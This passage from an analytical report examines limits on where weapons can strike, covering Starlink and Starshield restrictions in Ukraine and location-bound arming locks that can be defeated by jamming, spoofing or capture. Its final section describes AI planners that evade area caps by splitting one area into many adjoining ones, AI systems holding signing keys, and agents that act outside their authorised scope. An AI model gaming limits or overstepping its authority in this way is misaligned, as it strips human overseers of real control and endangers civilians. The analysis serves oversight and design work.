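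Russian military bloggers confirmed the outage. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cited a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said it had reduced attacks in some areas. Officers at the front gave more mixed accounts in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. One said that assaults had slowed, the Azov Corps' chief of staff had noticed no difference, and a drone operator expected a few weeks' relief. These accounts all date from the first days of the outage, before the Russians had had much time to find substitutes.

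The register also cut off some Ukrainian soldiers. One officer, Tetiana Chornovol, said she lost communication with two combat positions and had to bring in another system (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Many of those affected had bought their own terminals and had not yet registered them.

The speed limit also applied to Ukrainian drones. *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, says that the Ukrainian military could effectively use ordinary Starlink only for stationary purposes. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) cites a source in the armed forces who gave a much higher limit of 160 kilometres an hour.

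### The Starshield speed cap

For faster drones Ukraine relied on Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units reported that these terminals, too, were losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The units had received no warning and found out when missions failed. Washington was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries.

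On 24 October, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026) announced stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour. From 10 November, drone units hit the speed cap again. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US* cited a defence ministry source as saying that the cap now applied only over Russian-occupied territory. SpaceX replied that nothing had changed. If the Ukrainian measurements are right, the same terminal could stay connected at high speed on one side of the front and lose its connection on the other.

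The speed cap makes attack drones easier to shoot down. A drone crossing 100 kilometres of defended territory is exposed for 25 minutes at 240 kilometres an hour, and for 37.5 minutes at 160. Pilots told the Wall Street Journal that they now needed more drones for each target. The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* cited two military sources who described cancelled missions and very heavy losses. UA.News' *Zelenskyy says Starshield network restrictions remain in place in occupied territories* reported that some drones crash when the link fails.

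Musk has said Starlink's satellites are not meant for drone strikes that kill people. That view is reasonable, but a speed cap is a poor way to enforce it, because a slow drone can still carry a bomb and the cap also stops interceptors, which target other drones. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at up to 500 kilometres an hour. President Zelensky said Ukraine could now chase them only over territory it controlled, by which point it was often too late.

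Nobody has accepted responsibility for the cap. Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the claim in its title to two American officials and a Western one. A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request, and Musk said that the US government controls Starshield. According to Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense*, the Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk had given the order himself, possibly after talking to Trump.

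On 1 December a NATO official said that the alliance still could not tell who was making the decisions. Ukrainian units had been using Starshield for months by then, but the next day the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the contracts for it were not final and the system was not yet in operation, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо*.

### Limits in the weapon and limits in the network

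A supplier keeps control of a location limit enforced through a network it runs, but gives up most of that control when the limit is built into a weapon it hands over.

| | Limit inside the weapon | Limit in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The supplier before delivery, and afterwards anyone with access to the weapon and the right codes or skills | The network's operator, or a government that can instruct it |
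| How fast | Weapon by weapon, unless the weapon accepts remote updates | Within hours, for every terminal at once |
| Can someone defeat it locally? | Yes, with enough time and skill, because they have the hardware | They can't alter the network, but they can use another one or a terminal registered to someone else |
| What happens when contact is lost | The last stored limit stays in force | The user loses the service, and the operator can no longer influence the weapon |

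An army can test a weapon with a built-in limit when it arrives and plan around the result. It cannot do this with a network, as the Ukrainian units discovered in October. However, a network operator can adjust the limit as the front moves or correct a mistake on the same day, while a launcher keeps an outdated limit until someone updates it.

A network operator can only refuse to carry messages. This stops a drone that needs its pilot's commands all the way to the target, but not a weapon that received its route and target before launch. No satellite company could have stopped the Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia, because the drones flew without a link.

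A weapon that is cut off from one supplier's link may be able to use another. Starlink has never worked over Russia, yet Ukraine regularly strikes refineries and arms factories there. According to an analyst in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, drones switch to other connections near the border, including mobile phone networks. Some Ukrainian teams use HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that works inside Russia, but it requires specialists on hand during each mission. Ukraine still asked Washington to approve the use of Starlink over Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

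A network limit can also encourage weapons that don't depend on the network. A drone maker whose customers keep losing their satellite link can slow the drone down, fit another link or let software finish the attack. A pilot can still call off the strike with the first two options. Ukrainian units have so far looked mainly for other links, but mobile networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, and relaying signals from drone to drone takes expensive equipment and often delays the video.

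## Tying a weapon's arming to an approved area

No network operator can restrain a drone that flies without a link, so any limit on where it may attack has to be on board before launch. Location-bound arming puts that limit between the weapon's software and its warhead. The software can fly the weapon anywhere, but the warhead can arm only while the weapon computes that it is inside an approved area. If a software fault sends the weapon over a village, it should come down without exploding.

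### What the lock has to check

An officer approves an area and a time window. Headquarters then signs this permission digitally, as manufacturers sign firmware, so the weapon can check permissions but can't create them. The signature must also cover the weapon's serial number, or someone could copy a permission from one weapon to another.

The permission is stored in memory that the mission software, which steers the weapon and picks its targets, cannot alter. A separate unit reads the permission and calculates the weapon's position from its own sensors, much as NASA's Safeguard does for a civilian drone. The warhead can't arm without a recent signal from this unit, so the permission lapses if the unit breaks or loses power.

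The unit sends the signal only if the signature is valid and three other conditions hold at the same moment:

t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂,  d ≥ m,  a ≤ A

Here t is the current time, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the window. The weapon's distance inside the boundary is d, and m is a safety margin. The time since the last trustworthy position fix is a, and A is the longest the unit may go without one.

Suppose the permission runs from 14:00 to 14:20, with a margin of 150 metres and a limit of one minute between fixes. At 14:12, a weapon 400 metres inside the boundary with a fix 20 seconds old can arm. It could not arm at 14:21, or at 14:15 if its last fix were two minutes old. For a weapon that dives at its target, d should refer to the point it is about to hit.

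Unlike the coded locks on nuclear weapons, this lock depends on a position that an enemy can falsify.

### A concept from 2007 and a fuze in service

*Stealing the Sword* (2007), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a similar design. RAND's researchers worried that terrorists could use satellite-guided mortars to kill a speaker at an open-air event from far beyond any guarded perimeter. They proposed a mortar that would be fully capable only within a set time window or "geographic box".

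In this concept, the mortar shell has no power in storage. It switches on just before firing and exchanges codes with the launcher, which releases or withholds the satellite guidance. A shell without permission still flies and explodes like an ordinary one. That was enough for the purpose, since it would give terrorists nothing beyond the mortars they already had. A lock meant to confine a weapon to an approved area must also stop it from exploding elsewhere.

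RAND advised designers to make the lock resist small groups and individuals with limited outside help, because protection against a national laboratory would cost too much. It also recommended including the lock in the design from the start, since a lock added later is usually easier to bypass. The study left the engineering to others. No published test of an area lock on a conventional warhead has been found.

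The American Precision Guidance Kit, which replaces the ordinary fuze in a 155-millimetre artillery shell, steers the shell by satellite navigation and makes its arming depend on where it will land. According to the U.S. Army, the kit predicts about five seconds before impact whether the shell will land within 150 metres of the target. If not, the shell lands without exploding. This is much simpler than confining a weapon that searches an area, because a person has already chosen the target and the limit surrounds a single point. Still, the Army planned to buy 102,921 of these fuzes, which shows that a location condition on arming can go into large-scale production.

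The required accuracy was that half of all shells should land within 50 metres of the target. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the share that lands further away than R metres is

2^−(R/50)²

At 150 metres this is 2⁻⁹, or about one shell in 500. Half of the unguided shells fired at maximum range land within 267 metres, and on the same assumption about 80 per cent land more than 150 metres away. The check therefore mainly catches shells whose guidance has failed.

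DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, measured a median miss distance of only 10 metres. The fuze's reliability was 92.1 per cent, just above the required 92, but the sample was small enough that the true rate could have been below 89 per cent. The testers also found that the fuze might be vulnerable to electronic attack by someone with physical access to it. An earlier DOT&E report listed resistance to jamming as a requirement only for a planned second version.

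### An enemy with a transmitter

An enemy's radio transmitter can affect only the weapon's position estimate, and its clock if the weapon sets it by satellite. It cannot alter the signed area or the mission software.

A reader's comment on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post by the security specialist Schneier, described a problem with missiles that would work only in Syria. If the lock disabled a missile when its signal was jammed, the Syrian government could disable the missiles from a distance with a cheap jammer. If the lock instead let a jammed missile fire, a terrorist could fire one in Newark after buying a jammer at a truck stop.

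Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 1,000 munitions and jamming leaves 30 per cent of them without a trustworthy position. A lock that fails closed disables those 300, while one that fails open lets them attack with no area limit. The designer must accept one of these outcomes, because a weapon without a trustworthy position cannot determine whether it is inside the area.

The enemy largely determines that percentage. If jamming affects a share p of the weapons and the lock fails closed, an army that wants 1,000 munitions able to arm must launch 1,000/(1 − p). That is about 1,430 when p is 30 per cent, 2,500 at 60 per cent and 10,000 at 90 per cent. Ordinary faults, like those in the artillery fuze, add to the number.

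Failing open removes the limit where it matters most. Armies place jammers around what they defend, often cities, bases near towns, and refineries, so the 300 weapons without a limit would mostly be flying near such places.

Armies will still be under pressure to choose a lock that fails open. When a weapon doesn't work, their own soldiers suffer, and they notice at once. RAND observes that the danger from a stolen weapon falls mainly on people outside the military, and the same is true of a weapon that strays. An inspector could easily miss which kind of lock an army chose, because both behave identically while the satellite signal is good. A rule that only required a lock would allow either kind.

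A short grace period reduces the loss from failing closed. With the cheap inertial sensors described earlier, the position error could reach roughly 620 metres three minutes after the last trustworthy fix. A unit that allows arming for those three minutes therefore needs a margin of at least 620 metres, which leaves 57 per cent of the area of a circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometres. If 200 of the 300 jammed weapons find a target within the three minutes, the lock disables 100 weapons instead of 300. A munition that searches for hours under jamming gains almost nothing from the grace period.

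Expiry can also limit the damage when a lock fails open. If the permission ends three minutes after the last fix, a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour can get at most 5 kilometres from that position, though it could still attack anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres.

A weapon whose permission has lapsed must still come down somewhere. The Geneva draft of December 2025 by the GGE on LAWS suggested that states make autonomous weapons easy to deactivate in time, or equip them to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Deactivation by radio is unreliable under jamming. Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands but sets off the warhead at an unplanned location. Making the warhead inert avoids the blast if the mechanism works. If it failed as often as the artillery fuze did in tests, about 24 of the 300 jammed munitions would come down with live warheads.

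### One transmitter, many weapons

Even without interference, some weapons will compute a position inside the area when they are just outside it. Suppose the error towards or away from the boundary follows a bell curve with a standard error σ of 50 metres, and the lock requires a margin m of 150 metres. (The artillery fuze's 50 metres is a different measure, the radius that contains half the shells.) A weapon whose computed position is exactly at the margin is really outside the area if its error exceeds three standard errors. The probability is

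P = 1 − Φ(m/σ) = 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.0013

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard errors. About 0.13 per cent of the weapons at the margin are therefore outside the area, or 13 in 10,000. For a weapon that computes a position 250 metres inside, the chance is only about 3 in 10 million.

This calculation treats each weapon's error as independent of the others. Spoofing breaks that assumption, because one transmitter can shift the computed positions of all the weapons within its range together. If it shifts them by a distance s towards the inside of the area, the probability becomes

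P = 1 − Φ((m − s)/σ)

| Common shift | Weapons at the margin that are really outside | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 13 |
| 50 m | 2.3% | 228 |
| 100 m | 16% | 1,587 |
| 150 m | 50% | 5,000 |
| 250 m | 98% | 9,772 |

The table applies to the side of the area where the shift makes weapons outside appear to be inside. On the opposite side, the same shift makes the lock disarm weapons that are inside.

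Widening the margin from 150 to 200 metres cuts random errors to about 3 in 100,000, but an enemy using spoofing only has to shift the positions by another 50 metres.

Suppose an army makes 100 attacks with 100 weapons each, and all the weapons compute positions at the margin. Chance errors would put about 13 of the 10,000 weapons outside the area, scattered over many attacks. If an enemy achieves a 250-metre shift in just one attack, nearly all 100 weapons in that attack are outside at once, on the same side. A misplaced map or a faulty software update could have the same effect without an enemy.

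Testing cannot establish how often this will happen. It would take more than 2,200 flawless flights to show that even the chance errors occur no more than 0.13 per cent of the time, and those flights would provide no evidence about any kind of spoofing the testers had not tried.

The danger of weapons arming in the wrong place is somewhat reduced because a defender seldom gains from an explosion just outside the approved area, which may happen in its own town. It usually wants the weapon not to explode at all, and can achieve this cheaply by jamming a lock that fails closed. Arming in the wrong place is more likely to be a side effect of spoofing meant to protect a target, unless the enemy wants the weapons to hit the attacker's own troops or wants the attacker blamed for killing civilians.

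### A captor with the weapon in hand

When the Obama administration was considering anti-aircraft missiles for Syrian rebels, an aide told Time that the administration was sceptical of built-in locks, asking, "How do you do a kill switch that someone on the ground can't undo?" Someone who has captured a weapon can work on it for months and control every signal its receiver picks up.

The signature still protects the permission. The secret key is at headquarters, so a captor can take the weapon apart without learning how to sign a new area. The position check is much weaker, because a captor can feed the weapon false satellite signals indoors, where no genuine ones compete with them. Expiry helps if the weapon has a reliable clock, but a munition may spend years in storage without power. Small Arms Survey suggested that a missile could instead read the time from satellites when it is switched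 on, but a captor could falsify that too.

Law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed a different kind of expiry in the Scientific American article *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. After a set date, the weapon would work only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite. Someone who captured the weapon would have to forge a signed message, which is far harder than imitating a clock signal. But an enemy could disarm the rightful owner's weapons by jamming the renewals.

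A captor may also attack the electronics directly. RAND cited Microsoft's Xbox console, whose security failed partly because the designers assumed that nobody could monitor a fast connection between two of its components. RAND recommended integrating the lock so closely with the navigation and flight software that a captor would have to replace all of them together. It also wanted to ensure that breaking into one weapon would not unlock the others. The modified DJI firmware shows this risk, since a small group's work was used on many thousands of drones.

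In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain conceded that security experts often regard physical possession as "game over", but he preferred to judge a lock by the time and effort needed to break it. James Bonomo, the 2007 study's lead author, made a similar argument in RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007). He expected that terrorists might overcome the controls, but only with significant effort and with unreliable weapons as the result, which should be enough to deter them.

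That may be true of a small group with easier ways to attack. But armed groups have already improvised power supplies for old anti-aircraft missiles, according to the Small Arms Survey, so some will make the effort. An army with workshops can do much more. The lock also leaves the explosive in the weapon, which may be all a captor wants.

The designer has to decide how the weapon should respond to tampering. It could destroy itself after several wrong codes, but a tired soldier's mistakes would also trigger this. If it stays intact, a captor can keep trying codes. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed for use against people, including for crime or terrorism.

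### The user's own troops

Soldiers who dislike the limit have better access to the weapon than any captor, because they store and service it and may hold the equipment that loads permissions into it. Zittrain noted in Scientific American that crews start a tank with a simple switch because keys are too easy to lose in battle, even though this lets anyone who climbs in drive it away.

Several commenters on Schneier's post objected on the soldiers' behalf. One wrote that a lock would put a rifle in a constant "maybe" state. Another predicted that after one failure in combat, the survivors would disable the lock on their weapons. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of what soldiers would do, but RAND also expected troops to trust these weapons less, because a mistake in unlocking one leaves it useless.

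Troops may not need to tamper with anything, because they can ask for a larger area. A permission covering a 50-kilometre radius for 24 hours passes every check if its signature is genuine. The separate unit and the protected memory then work as intended, but the limit restricts very little.

Who can sign therefore matters as much as how strong the signature is. If only a distant headquarters can sign and it takes 30 minutes, troops can't use the weapon against a target that will move in 10, so their commanders will ask for large areas in advance. If every company commander can sign, the areas can be small and up to date, but an enemy has many more keys to steal. RAND thought that weapons near the front should stay unlocked for extended periods to keep them usable. That is reasonable for preventing theft but works badly for protecting civilians, who may move into the area long before the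 permission ends.

The unit could limit what one officer can approve, for example by rejecting any area above 20 square kilometres, or any window longer than 30 minutes, unless a more senior headquarters had also signed. If it kept a record of every permission, investigators could see who had approved what. A government can still buy the same weapon without the lock.

Ukraine has reason to keep the lock partly because it is fighting on its own territory. craigssmith points out that Ukrainian weapons that kill civilians by mistake mostly kill Ukrainians, which gives Ukraine a strong incentive to limit them. An army fighting abroad has a weaker incentive.

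### Software that strays, and software that draws the area

The lock works best against faults in the weapon's own software. A navigation error, or an AI system that pursues its task in a way nobody intended, may take the weapon outside the approved area but cannot arm it there. This holds only if the software cannot change the stored permission, sign a new one or supply the position the unit uses. AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, so a boundary that an AI system can change offers little protection.

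Some designers will want the weapon to adjust its area as the battle moves. The Geneva draft would have barred a weapon from changing its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, but it would still have allowed small changes that add up. If the software may enlarge the radius by 5 per cent at a time, 20 changes make it 2.65 times as long and the area seven times as large. A simpler rule would let the weapon shrink its area or shorten its time window but never extend either. The reduced area lies inside the one people approved, so it needs no new approval.

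An AI system at headquarters is harder to restrain, because the lock does not check how the area was chosen. The system might study drone footage and reports of enemy movements, then propose areas for an officer to sign. If the system holds the signing key, no person approves the area, and the lock cannot detect that.

Approval can become a formality even when an officer signs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planner proposes 200 areas a day and misses an occupied building in 2 per cent of them. At two minutes each, the officer spends six hours and 40 minutes a day checking them. After a week of mostly sound proposals, the officer may look less carefully. If half of the four bad proposals get through, two areas a day with people in them receive a valid signature.

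Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The GGE on LAWS draft asked states to reduce it as far as possible, and to provide interfaces that operators can understand and training in the weapon's limitations. Headquarters could also measure it. If headquarters mixed 20 test proposals containing a known school or clinic into the queue and the officers rejected only 12, they would have missed 40 per cent of these obvious errors. Headquarters could then give each officer fewer proposals, although the planner would lose much of its speed.

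A planner can also comply with each limit and still defeat its purpose. If the unit accepts no area above 20 square kilometres, the planner could propose 25 adjoining areas of that size for 25 weapons, covering 500 square kilometres in total. A program designed to find as many targets as possible could produce this plan without anyone intending to evade the limit. Each weapon checks only its own permission, so someone at headquarters would have to add up all the current permissions to notice.

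Like any area limit, the lock does not prevent targeting errors inside the approved area. A munition that misidentifies a delivery van as a military truck can still arm if the van is within the boundary.

Trust in the lock could increase deaths. In Scientific American, Zittrain shared the worry that governments would supply more weapons if they trusted the locks. Commanders might likewise launch more of them. If a lock halved the civilian deaths per launch but commanders relying on it launched three times as many weapons, civilian deaths would rise by half.
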